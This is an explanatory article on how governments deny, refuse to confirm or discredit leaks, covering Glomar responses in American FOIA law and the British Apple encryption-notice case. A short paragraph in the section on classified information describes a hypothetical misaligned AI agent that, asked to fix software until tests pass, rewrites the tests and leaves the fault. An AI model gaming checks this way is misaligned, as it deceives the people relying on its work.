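# How governments deny, refuse to confirm and discredit leaks

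## What a government can say when a secret leaks

A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of secret information to the public or the press. Officials can respond in a fairly small number of ways. They can refuse to confirm the information, deny it, attack the leaker, call the documents fake, or accept the documents but dispute their meaning. Any of these responses can be honest, because leakers misread what they see, early intelligence reports are often wrong, and some secrets protect lives. But officials with something to hide can say the same things, and newspaper readers usually can't quickly tell the difference.

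### Classified information

Much of what leaks from governments is classified, meaning that an official has formally designated it as secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal office that oversees classification, announced new appeal procedures under it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

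An official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and the weak points of important systems. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The level depends on how severe the damage is likely to be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify should leave the information unclassified.

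Under section 1.1(c) of the order, information does not lose its classification automatically when someone discloses it without permission. Only certain officials can declassify it, chiefly the one who classified it, that person's successor or supervisor, and people with written authority to do so. So even if millions of people have read a secret, a civil servant who confirms it to a reporter without permission still makes an unauthorised disclosure.

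The government also has no duty to comment on a secret once it is published. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but one of its nine exemptions covers properly classified records. Section 3.6(a) of the executive order on classification also lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record when the record's existence is itself classified.

The condition about government ownership or control excludes most of what private companies keep secret, including much of what AI developers learn from testing their own models. Companies protect that knowledge with contracts and trade-secret law. Some of it concerns misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. For example, if a programmer asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to repair faulty software until it passes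 a set of tests, a misaligned agent might leave the fault in place and rewrite the tests. A leak about such behaviour could come from a company or from a government agency that uses or examines its models, and either could reply as governments have to leaks of other secrets.

### Five replies

Officials concede least when they refuse to say whether leaked information is true or false. This is usually called non-confirmation. When the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the CIA had still never confirmed whether it ran a secret detention site in Poland two decades earlier. American lawyers call non-confirmation in reply to a records request a Glomar response, after a CIA salvage ship. Non-confirmation works best when an agency uses it habitually, for false stories as well as true ones. If the agency denied every false story and declined to comment only on true ones, people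 could tell which were true.

A government that issues a denial makes a claim that later evidence can contradict. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, leaked documents showed otherwise. Careful officials therefore often word their denials narrowly. A minister who says there are "no plans" to do something has not ruled it out, though many listeners will think the minister has. Reporters who covered the Watergate scandal popularised the term "non-denial denial" for such statements.

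Officials can also attack the leaker without addressing whether the information is true. In June 2025, after someone leaked an intelligence assessment of American air strikes on Iran, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed an "anonymous, low-level loser", according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Treasonous' — Trump, Witkoff slam intel leak undermining US strikes on Iran*. Such an attack tends to imply that the documents are real, because it accuses someone of revealing a secret.

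Calling leaked documents fake shifts the argument to whether they are authentic. When classified Pentagon papers appeared on the chat platform Discord in 2023, South Korean officials called much of the material fabricated. A claim of forgery seems to concede less than an accusation of betrayal, but outsiders can test it by authenticating the documents, which means checking that they are genuine and unaltered. A false claim sometimes succeeds anyway because the public knows that forgeries exist. Researchers call this benefit to the liar the liar's dividend.

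A government concedes the most when it accepts a leaked document as genuine and offers a counter-narrative, a rival official account of what the leak means or why someone leaked it. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had written the leaked Iran assessment, described it as a "preliminary, low confidence report" that it would refine as more intelligence came in.

### Several replies at once

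Governments rarely give only one reply to a leak, and the Iran leak shows how quickly the replies can multiply. American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and President Donald Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The DIA issued its assessment on 23 June, and CNN reported it the next day. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) cites two people familiar with the document, who said that the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact and that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the strikes.

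The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. Leavitt called the assessment "flat-out wrong" and accused the leaker of trying to demean the president and discredit the pilots. Steve Witkoff, a presidential envoy, called the leak treasonous. The next day, the White House press release *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025) pointed out that the assessment used intelligence from one day after the strike and acknowledged gaps in its information, and that the DIA had not coordinated it with other agencies.

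Officials gave four of the five replies in about a day and only hinted at the fifth. Leavitt spoke of an "alleged assessment" but also complained that it was top secret, and the press release used "fake" to describe CNN's story. No official in these statements claimed that the document was forged. The DIA made such a claim even harder by saying that it was helping to investigate the unauthorised disclosure of classified information, which came close to confirming that the document was real.

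Some of the White House's points were fair. A damage assessment made a day after a bombing may well be wrong, and the press release also quoted outside specialists, including the nuclear analyst David Albright, who judged that American and Israeli attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme. But the officials who dismissed the assessment as premature were themselves announcing total obliteration three days after the strikes. The assessment's low confidence was a reason to doubt its finding, but not evidence that the opposite was true.

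Replies can also change as a story develops. *Reactivity, staged retreat and efficacy in blame avoidance*, a comparison of political scandals in four advanced democracies, uses the term "staged retreat" for one hypothesis about how office-holders respond to personal blame. The idea also applies to leaks. An official who has refused to comment can still deny the story or explain it later, but one who has accepted a document as genuine can hardly go back to calling it a forgery.

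### Four things a reply can affect

A government's reply to a leak affects more than whether people believe the leak, and officials may care more about its other effects.

People can accept every word of a leak and still not blame the government. The day before CNN's report, Vice President JD Vance had already offered an argument that would allow this. Even if Iran still had its 408.6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, Vance said, it could no longer enrich the material further or turn it into a weapon, and that counted as success. A listener who agreed could believe that the uranium had survived and still credit the administration with a victory. (The leaked finding about the centrifuges, if correct, was more awkward, because Vance's argument depended on Iran having lost the ability to use them.)

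A reply can also shift attention, giving people something else to talk about without changing what they believe or whom they blame. The last of the four "facts" in the White House press release was unrelated to the state of an Iranian enrichment plant. It concerned an earlier story by the same CNN reporter about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the previous president. The hunt for a leaker can also divert attention, since each arrest or accusation is news. A flat refusal to comment, by contrast, gives reporters nothing new to print.

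A newspaper report that convinces nearly everyone may still be of little use to courts or legislators, because judges need admissible evidence and legislators need witnesses and documents. A government's reply can therefore persuade nobody and still help keep courts and legislators from acting, which is what matters most to the government.

Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, says the CIA held him at a site in Poland in 2002 and 2003. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the CIA had held and tortured him there. Polish prosecutors asked the United States for information both before and after that judgment, but the Department of Justice refused. Zubaydah then asked an American court to order two former CIA contractors to testify for the Polish investigation. The government objected under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court when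 disclosure would harm national security.

An appeals court thought that the privilege could not cover the site's existence because a state secret must first be a secret. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that an insider's confirmation carries more weight than newspaper reports or even a foreign court's findings, because it "leaves virtually no doubt". Twelve of Zubaydah's thirteen requests for documents mentioned Poland, so almost any answer from the contractors would have confirmed or denied the site's existence. The Court ordered the application dismissed. The refusal to confirm the location therefore kept the testimony from Zubaydah, even though many people, including a European court, had long since concluded where the site was. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) explains that some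 of the justices suggested he could file again with questions that did not point to Poland.

### Why governments keep secrets, and why that causes concern

The CIA's director gave the Court two reasons for staying silent about something so widely reported. Silence left some doubt about whether the reports were true, and it showed foreign intelligence services that the United States would keep its promises to them, whatever the press had printed and however many years had passed. The second reason is stronger in a case like this one because it holds even if nobody doubts the reports. An ally that sees Washington confirm one secret partnership has reason to worry that Washington will confirm theirs too.

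A government may also refuse to confirm or deny a leak to protect its sources and methods. A rival that learns how its messages are being intercepted can change how it sends them, and one that learns who has been informing on it can arrest or kill that person. Executive Order 13526 therefore gives the identities of confidential human sources some of its longest protection, with exemptions from automatic release at 25 years and again at 50. A leak may already have done part of the damage, but a hostile service still has to work out whether the leaked claim is accurate, and an official answer would settle that question.

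These responses sound the same when the secret is a crime or a blunder. Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, but an outsider who hears "neither confirm nor deny" cannot check whether they have obeyed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought that the government's real aim in Zubaydah's case was to impede the Polish investigation and avoid further embarrassment over past misdeeds. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the government had good reason to protect the location, but would have let Zubaydah seek testimony about his treatment that left the location out. Her approach deserves more notice because it treats the legitimate secret and the alleged wrong as separable.

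There is also plenty of evidence that agencies keep too much secret for too long, whatever their motives. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls overclassification a longstanding problem. The board, which advises the president and Congress, has been pressing for the release of seventeen interview transcripts collected by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. They were still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's wishes. People who want a record declassified can appeal to a panel of senior officials, but in August 2026 the panel had a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed its deadline to answer.

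## "Neither confirm nor deny" in American law

A federal agency must reply to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, whereas a press office can ignore a question about a leak. Requesters can sue over the agency's reply, so American judges have spent half a century deciding when an agency may refuse to say whether it even has the records, and whether it may keep refusing after newspapers have published the secret, and they have usually sided with the agency.

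### The ship and the first refusal

A Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in March 1968. The Soviets searched for months without finding it, but American intelligence located the wreck, and the CIA set out to raise it without Moscow noticing. As a cover story, the billionaire Howard Hughes would announce that a new ship was going to collect valuable minerals from the ocean floor, according to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide by the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal office that helps settle disputes over records requests. The ship was called the Hughes Glomar Explorer ("Glomar" is short for Global Marine), and its crew began the salvage in June 1974.

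Reporters learned of the operation after burglars stole Hughes's private files, which included papers on his agreement with the CIA. The agency tried to keep the story out of the press, but it broke in February 1975, and some of the articles that followed were about these efforts. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for its records of them, including letters, telephone logs and notes of visits, but not for records of the salvage itself. The government had not admitted any connection with the ship, however, and a list of calls to editors would have effectively confirmed one.

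The CIA refused, and it also rejected the appeal she made within the agency. Its letter of 21 May 1975 stated that government involvement in the ship's activities could "neither be confirmed nor denied", and that the existence or non-existence of any records was itself classified. (A catchier version, which OGIS quotes, adds that "hypothetically" any such information would be classified.)

The idea was almost a century old by then. David Langbart, in *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, traces its first known use in the American government to June 1878, when Secretary of State William Evarts ordered his staff to give neither affirmative nor negative replies to outsiders who asked what the department had done or planned to do. His reason is unclear. The people his clerks turned away had no legal right to an answer, but Phillippi was able to sue under the Freedom of Information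 Act.

In *Harriet Ann Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit reversed a district judge's ruling for the CIA. The district judge had ruled after reading two secret affidavits (sworn written statements) without letting Phillippi's lawyers take part. The appeals court accepted that an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether it has records, which Phillippi had not disputed, but it objected to how the CIA had defended its refusal. It held that an agency must first file a public affidavit that explains the refusal in as much detail as possible. The requester may then challenge the explanation and seek more evidence about it. Only after that, and only if necessary, should the judge read secret material alone. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA needed only to cite the statute in which Congress had exempted it from any law that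 would make it disclose its staff's functions.

The government had meanwhile undercut its refusal to confirm or deny by disclosing, in a Los Angeles tax case, that it owned the ship. Papers from that case also mentioned a "recovery program" under commercial cover. Wagner, in *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse*, recounts that the Carter administration then dropped the refusal and withheld the records instead. Phillippi still lost the case, which concerned the CIA's dealings with the press. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit reasoned, according to a summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981), that the press reports might be true or might be a fallback cover story created by the CIA, and that the records would show which. The court added that the CIA could not spread and protect such a story without "controlled leaks of disinformation", so the ruling protected the agency's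 ability to mislead the press.

### Why the existence of a file can be secret

When an agency receives a FOIA request, it normally searches its files and cites an exemption for anything it withholds. The requester learns that the record exists, which usually does no harm. But some requests are so specific that either confirming or denying that a record exists would reveal sensitive information.

In January 2010 hackers attacked Google, mainly targeting the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2012), a privacy group, Google then contacted the National Security Agency (NSA), and the national press widely reported that the two were collaborating. EPIC asked the NSA for records of the relationship, and the agency refused. NSA official Diane Janosek wrote in a declaration, quoted by Courthouse News, that acknowledging whether a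 relationship existed would reveal whether the NSA thought the attack mattered for critical government systems. The hackers could infer from a yes that the agency took their methods seriously, and from a no that it probably didn't. An appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012).

The same logic applies to people. Suppose someone asks the FBI for the investigative file on a neighbour who has never faced a public accusation. If the FBI replied that it had the file but could not release it, the neighbour would be under suspicion from then on. OGIS gives a similar example, and another about the disciplinary records of a well-known government employee. In all these cases the agency has to refuse whether or not it has records.

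### From request to ruling

James Connell's attempt to get records about Guantánamo Bay shows how a case proceeds. Connell represents one of fourteen prisoners whom the CIA transferred there in September 2006. In 2014 a Senate committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's detention programme. The summary stated that the prisoners remained under the CIA's "operational control" after the transfer, although they were officially in military custody. In May 2017 Connell asked the CIA for its records on that control. When the agency asked him to be more precise, he specified Camp 7, a part of the base, and a five-month period.

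An agency that intends to refuse confirmation ordinarily doesn't search for the records. But it may split the request, searching the files it openly acknowledges and refusing to discuss the rest. The CIA did this with James Connell's request, as the D.C. Circuit's *James G. Connell, III v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024) recounts. It searched a database of records that it had already released or reviewed for release, and found three. It released two with redactions, withheld the third, and refused to say whether it had any others. It first answered in September 2020, more than three years after the request.

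The agency must base its refusal on one of FOIA's nine exemptions. Intelligence agencies usually use Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3, which covers information protected by another statute. The CIA relies on the National Security Act, which requires officials to protect intelligence sources and methods. Exemption 3 is easier for the CIA to use because it has to show only that such a statute exists and that the information falls under it, and the courts do not ask whether the secret has become less sensitive with age.

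A requester who thinks the refusal is wrong appeals first to the agency and then sues in a federal district court. Connell sued in March 2021, after the CIA missed its deadline for deciding his appeal. In court, the agency files a public affidavit explaining its refusal, a right that Phillippi won for later requesters. The judge decides whether the explanation is "logical or plausible" and gives substantial weight to the agency's opinion on national security. Judges also accept that a trivial fact can help an adversary who combines it with many others.

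This standard is much less strict than the 1976 court's demand for as much detail as possible. In Connell's case, a CIA officer declared that an answer could expose the agency's sources, methods, priorities, resources and relationships with other agencies. The D.C. Circuit said the CIA could arguably have given more detail about what an answer would reveal, but accepted the declaration. Connell had not argued that the declaration was too vague, so the judges had less reason to ask for more.

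### What counts as official acknowledgment

A requester can defeat a Glomar response by proving that the government has already officially acknowledged the fact it is refusing to confirm. A leak does not count, however many people have read it. The D.C. Circuit gave the usual statement of the test in *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), crediting a 1983 case. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released, must match it, and must already be public through an official and documented disclosure.

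The historian Alan Fitzgibbon was studying the disappearance of Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile and critic of the Dominican dictatorship who was last seen outside a New York subway station in 1956. The CIA admitted having hundreds of relevant documents, so this was not a Glomar case, but it withheld the location of one of its stations. A district judge ordered the agency to release the location because a congressional committee had revealed the station in 1975. The committee's evidence concerned 1960 and 1961 and Fitzgibbon's documents concerned 1956, but the judge saw no reason why disclosure for a slightly earlier date would cause more embarrassment. The appeals court reversed the order because the periods did not match and because it thought the CIA's director should assess the harm.

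A Glomar response conceals whether records exist, so the requester has to show only that the government has revealed their existence, not their contents. The historian Paul Wolf did this in 2007. He had asked for CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in 1948, and he cited a congressional hearing from the same year at which the CIA's director read aloud from agency files on Gaitán. However, Wagner notes that the district court later let the CIA withhold all the records it had newly acknowledged.

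Few disclosures are as clear as a director reading from the file, and most of the others do not count as "official." An official statement must come from the agency itself or from someone above it, such as the president. The D.C. Circuit has held that the FBI, the State Department and Congress cannot acknowledge a secret on the CIA's behalf. In one case, the CIA could refuse to say whether it kept a particular person's employment records even though the federal personnel office had stated that it did.

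The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, went further in a case about a former CIA officer, Valerie Plame Wilson. She had a letter on CIA stationery that gave the exact dates of her service, and a member of Congress had published it in the Congressional Record. The court agreed that the letter was reliable evidence but still ruled that the CIA had not officially acknowledged the dates. The test is therefore whether the responsible officials have deliberately given up the secret, and how sure the public is matters little.

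### Drones and tweets

Two cases show that judges can differ in how they treat statements by presidents and CIA directors, the people best placed to acknowledge a secret. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill selected people. The CIA refused to confirm or deny having any, because an answer would reveal whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them.

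By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled on the refusal in March 2013, officials had spoken publicly about drone strikes several times. President Obama had discussed strikes on al-Qaeda in an online forum. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had described them in a speech on the president's instructions. Leon Panetta, as CIA director, had answered a question about drone strikes in Pakistan by praising the operations' precision and calling them "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership.

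None of these men had said that the CIA held documents on the subject, so their statements did not exactly match what the agency was keeping secret. The judges in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* used common sense to infer that such documents existed. They reasoned that an intelligence agency obviously has an interest in its own government's drone strikes and will therefore have documents about them, and that Panetta could hardly have vouched for the strikes' precision without reading one. The court refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

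The ACLU had won the right to have the CIA admit that it had documents, but the CIA could still argue that all of them were exempt. Normally an agency must then file a Vaughn index, a list of what it is withholding and why. In a parallel case in New York, the CIA was proposing a "no number, no list" response, in which it would admit to having documents but say nothing else about them. The court said this might be proper in unusual circumstances, if the agency provided a particularly persuasive affidavit.

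EPIC had lost its case against the NSA in the same court ten months earlier. According to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy*, the outcomes differed because the court in the drone case relied on what officials had said, while EPIC had widespread news reports but no acknowledgment from the NSA.

A president's public statements do not always prevent an agency from giving a Glomar response. On 19 July 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Trump had ended a covert CIA programme to arm and train Syrian rebels. Five days later Trump wrote on Twitter that the paper had "fabricated the facts" about his ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The New York Times asked the CIA for records of the programme Trump had mentioned, received a Glomar response and sued.

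In the Second Circuit's *The New York Times, Matthew Rosenberg v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020), two of the three judges sided with the CIA. They thought Trump might have been repeating the Post's account of the payments to call it false. Neither the tweet nor an interview he gave the next day mentioned the CIA, and the judges concluded that "lingering doubts" remained. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He pointed out that the Post had never described the payments as massive, dangerous or wasteful, so Trump could not have been repeating its description, and that payments can be wasteful only if they are made. In the interview, Trump had also complained that "a lot of al-Qaeda" was receiving the weapons.

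Katzmann's reading of the tweet is much more natural than the majority's. He also pointed out that earlier courts had used "lingering doubt" to mean doubt about whether an unofficial source was accurate, while the majority applied the phrase to doubt about what a president meant. The majority's observation that Trump never named the CIA is harder to dismiss, since another agency could have made the payments. But in the drone case, Obama and Brennan hadn't named the CIA as the operator either, and the court thought it absurd to suppose that the CIA took no interest in the drones.

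Lower-ranking officials have occasionally revealed more. In 2018 a federal judge in New York rejected a Glomar response about a raid in Yemen because Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, had spoken about the CIA's role in it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Glomar*. An official who rebuts a damaging story therefore takes a legal risk that silence would avoid, and a clearer rebuttal increases that risk.

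### Insiders, senators and the Supreme Court

When Abu Zubaydah sought to question two former CIA contractors about the Polish site, the Supreme Court decided the case under the state secrets privilege rather than FOIA, and it did not apply the three-part test. But it similarly distinguished disclosures by the agency from disclosures by others. The Court treated the contractors' testimony as equivalent to a disclosure by the CIA because they had played a central role in the events. Justice Breyer took some support from the FOIA cases on this point, in a passage that only two other justices joined.

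Connell used that ruling to argue that if well-placed people outside the CIA can in effect confirm its secrets, a Senate committee could too, especially one that had studied the CIA's own files. The agency had also commented on drafts of the committee's report and taken part in the review that declassified the summary. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in August 2024, saying that the committee was not an insider and had played no part in the events, and that the CIA's comments on the drafts did not make the committee's statements the agency's own.

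The FOIA cases are somewhat at odds with Zubaydah's, though in practice the CIA keeps its secret under both. The D.C. Circuit has held that former employees who publish what they know do not speak for the agency, even when the CIA has reviewed the text. Yet the Supreme Court let the government stop the former contractors from testifying because it considered their word close enough to the agency's own. One can defend the difference, because sworn testimony under a court order is harder to doubt than a memoir.

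Connell also argued that, even if outsiders' statements could not waive the CIA's right to stay silent, they were evidence that its explanation was implausible. He offered testimony from the camp's commander, papers from an interagency meeting and findings by a military judge. The court refused to consider such material, calling the argument an "end-run" around the official acknowledgment rule. It did consider the two documents the CIA had released. They mentioned a visit by the CIA's director and contacts with the Defense Department, but one gave the military exclusive control of the prisoners, so they did not help him.

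The refusal put the D.C. Circuit at odds with the Second Circuit. In 2016 a divided Second Circuit panel had decided that disclosures by the FBI were relevant to a Glomar response from the CIA, in a suit by the son of a Cuban diplomat who had defected. Connell asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The ACLU of D.C., which helped represent him, reports on its page *Connell v. CIA* that the Court declined on 30 June 2025, eight years after his original records request. This left the D.C. Circuit's rule in force and the disagreement between the circuits unresolved.

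The rule against outside evidence sensibly keeps a careless statement by one agency from forcing another to reveal a secret that the first didn't fully understand. But it also makes judges decide whether an explanation is plausible while ignoring most of what a historian or a foreign intelligence service would consult first. Connell may have been wrong about what the CIA's files contained, but the rule made the strength of his outside evidence irrelevant.

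### How often agencies do it

Agencies publish yearly statistics on FOIA requests, but the figures generally leave out Glomar responses. In 2022 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' legal rights, set out to count them by sending FOIA requests to every federal department and agency. By January 2024 nearly 300 agencies and offices had provided data. In *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, the group reports that they issued more than 5,000 Glomar responses in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, or roughly 1,000 a year. About a third of those that answered had issued at least one.

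The NSA accounted for more than 2,700, just over half. The Air Force's Office of Special Investigations had 608, the U.S. Marshals Service 282 and the Department of Veterans Affairs 202. The real total must be higher, because the count omits the CIA and the FBI, which both use the response often. The FBI denied the request on the ground that answering it would require research, and the CIA was still processing it in March 2024.

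Outside the NSA, 79.2 percent of Glomar responses cited the exemption for law enforcement records, and 65.8 percent cited the one for personal privacy (many cited both). Most of these responses were probably about whether an agency had a file on a named person, and were unrelated to leaks. The count also doesn't show how many of the 5,000 refusals concerned something the public already knew. Critics object most to refusals of that kind.

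### The argument over deference

Judges have given several reasons for trusting agencies on this. In *Paul Hoch v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), an unpublished ruling, the D.C. Circuit disregarded press reports because official confirmation removes doubt and can cause diplomatic trouble even when no doubt was left. The CIA's director later gave much the same reasons in Zubaydah's case. The Supreme Court reasoned in a 1985 case that people who risk their lives by talking to the CIA will not feel safe if they know that a judge with little experience of intelligence work may later decide whether to name them. The D.C. Circuit relied on that case in ruling against Fitzgibbon.

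Wessler (2010), in *[We] Can Neither Confirm nor Deny the Existence or Nonexistence of Records*, argues that the courts defer too much. Judges often justify their deference by the separation of powers, under which each branch of government should keep to its own work. Wessler thinks this principle supports closer scrutiny, as does an agency's conflict of interest in judging its own secrets. The case for secrecy is strong when informants are involved, but weaker when the secret is a telephone call to a newspaper editor.

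Wagner worries that a requester who receives a Glomar response can dispute only the agency's explanation, rather than challenging the refusal document by document. The judge may also be reading a fuller version of that explanation in private. Wagner also objects that agencies now use this Cold War device to protect much more mundane secrets. In 2014 a New York Times reporter wrote about a Postal Service programme that recorded the names and addresses on selected people's mail. He had obtained records of it under FOIA, and the paper had put 35 pages of documents online. When another news outlet asked for the same records, the Postal Service refused to confirm or deny that they existed.

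Local police forces have also adopted the Glomar response. The New York City police gave it to two Muslim men who had separately asked whether officers had been watching them or their organisations. In 2014 one judge upheld the refusal to Talib Abdur-Rashid, an imam, because an answer might endanger investigations and informants. Another ruled for Samir Hashmi, the treasurer of a Muslim student group, and warned that the response would "build an impregnable wall" around the department's anti-terrorism work. Wagner fears that such refusals will be harder to check in small towns, where fewer people know the law well enough to challenge them.

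A stricter standard would harm the agencies less than they tend to suggest, at least where senior officials have already spoken. As Katzmann stressed in the Syria case, an agency that loses its Glomar response only has to admit that records exist, and can then contest the release of each one. The agencies have a better argument where nobody in authority has spoken, because a judge who wrongly orders an admission cannot undo it.

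Some judges have upheld the practice despite misgivings. Joe Hunt, on trial in California for the murder of an Iranian man, asked the CIA for records on the victim, hoping to clear himself. The agency would not confirm or deny having any. In 1992 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the law allowed this, but observed that the courts were now "only a short step" from exempting all CIA records from FOIA. The judges wrote that this might well be contrary to what Congress had intended, but that it was up to Congress to fix it.

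## Refusing to confirm what is already public: two British cases

British governments have refused to discuss their interception of private communications since the nineteenth century. "Neither confirm nor deny" is a policy rather than a law, as Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), so ministers have to persuade judges to respect it whenever a secret comes up in court. They usually succeed, but two recent cases went badly for them. In both, the government asked judges to protect a secret that someone on its own side had apparently already told journalists. In a dispute with Apple, the judges inferred this from newspaper stories. In a case about an informant for MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, a reporter had recordings.

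### An order Apple could not discuss

A technical capability notice is an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a communications company to develop and keep the ability to help with surveillance. The authorities still need a warrant to carry out any surveillance. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption it has applied, so that data obtained under a warrant is readable. The Act forbids the company from revealing that it has received a notice without the minister's permission.

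On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple such a notice in January. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read most of what customers store. According to the Post, Britain wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, which had no known precedent in a major democracy. Apple declined to comment. The Times then reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story. But the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and domestic security, officially refused to say whether any notice existed.

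Two weeks after the Post's story, Apple withdrew the setting from British customers. The law prevented it from telling them whether a notice was the reason. Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

The government wanted to keep even the lawsuit secret and asked the tribunal not to list the first hearing publicly. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, refused, calling a wholly secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step" that the evidence did not justify. They listed the hearing without the parties' names and held it in private on 14 March. On 7 April they ruled that naming the parties and the subject of the case would not damage national security. They added that their judgment neither confirmed nor denied the press reports. It was now official that Apple was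 suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue these notices, but nobody would say whether she had issued one to Apple.

### Arguing on assumed facts

The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought their own challenge in March, together with two individuals. They asked the tribunal to decide whether the government could keep refusing to confirm the notice. The tribunal declined that summer because the argument would have delayed Apple's case, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). It planned instead to hear both challenges on "assumed facts".

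Under this method, the judges assume for the sake of argument that a notice exists and hear public debate about whether it would be lawful. They can then apply their conclusions to the real facts in a closed hearing. The tribunal had used the same method in cases about British surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, exposed in 2013. It did so even though the US government had already admitted some of what he leaked.

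Assumed facts let the public hear a legal argument that would otherwise take place in private, without any official having to reveal anything. They work well for abstract questions, such as whether the Act applies outside Britain, but much less well for deciding whether an order goes further than it needs to, because that depends on what the order requires. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* complains that the parties had to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist".

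Meanwhile, officials kept talking about the demand. On 20 July 2025 the Financial Times, citing "two senior British officials", reported that the government was looking for a way out of its clash with the Trump administration over it. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote on X that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate" for a back door into Americans' encrypted data, in a post that drew more than three million views. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Privacy International understood to cover only British users. The article quoted the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny any notice, and cited "two senior British government figures" on whether Washington was still pressing Britain to rescind the order.

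The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

Between the two claims, the government won a smaller dispute. Someone had asked the Home Office for information about the notice under Britain's freedom of information law, and it had refused to say whether it held any. On 5 February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on such complaints, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The decision relied on section 23(5) of the law, which covers information that comes from or relates to the security agencies. Because that exemption is absolute, the Home Office did not have to show that confirmation would do any harm, whereas harm was the main issue before the tribunal.

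### Why the tribunal confirmed the notice

At the hearing on 17 September 2026, the government defended its general policy of non-confirmation as well as its refusal to confirm Apple's notice. The policy depends on consistency. If the Home Office confirmed Apple's notice, it would face the same question about every other large technology company, and criminals could compare the answers when choosing where to store files. The government's lawyer told the tribunal that abandoning the policy would "provide material assistance to hostile actors", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

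The law favoured the government. The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would damage national security, however much the public might want to know, and judges normally accept a minister's assessment of that damage unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Yet in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, on 19 November 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) found that the government had failed to show any damage, and they confirmed the notice themselves. Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

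One reason was that the notice was already widely known. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" knew about it, and that people could find out by asking Google's chatbot, as Stanciuc reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026). They called it "fanciful" to think that confirmation would tell a malicious actor anything new.

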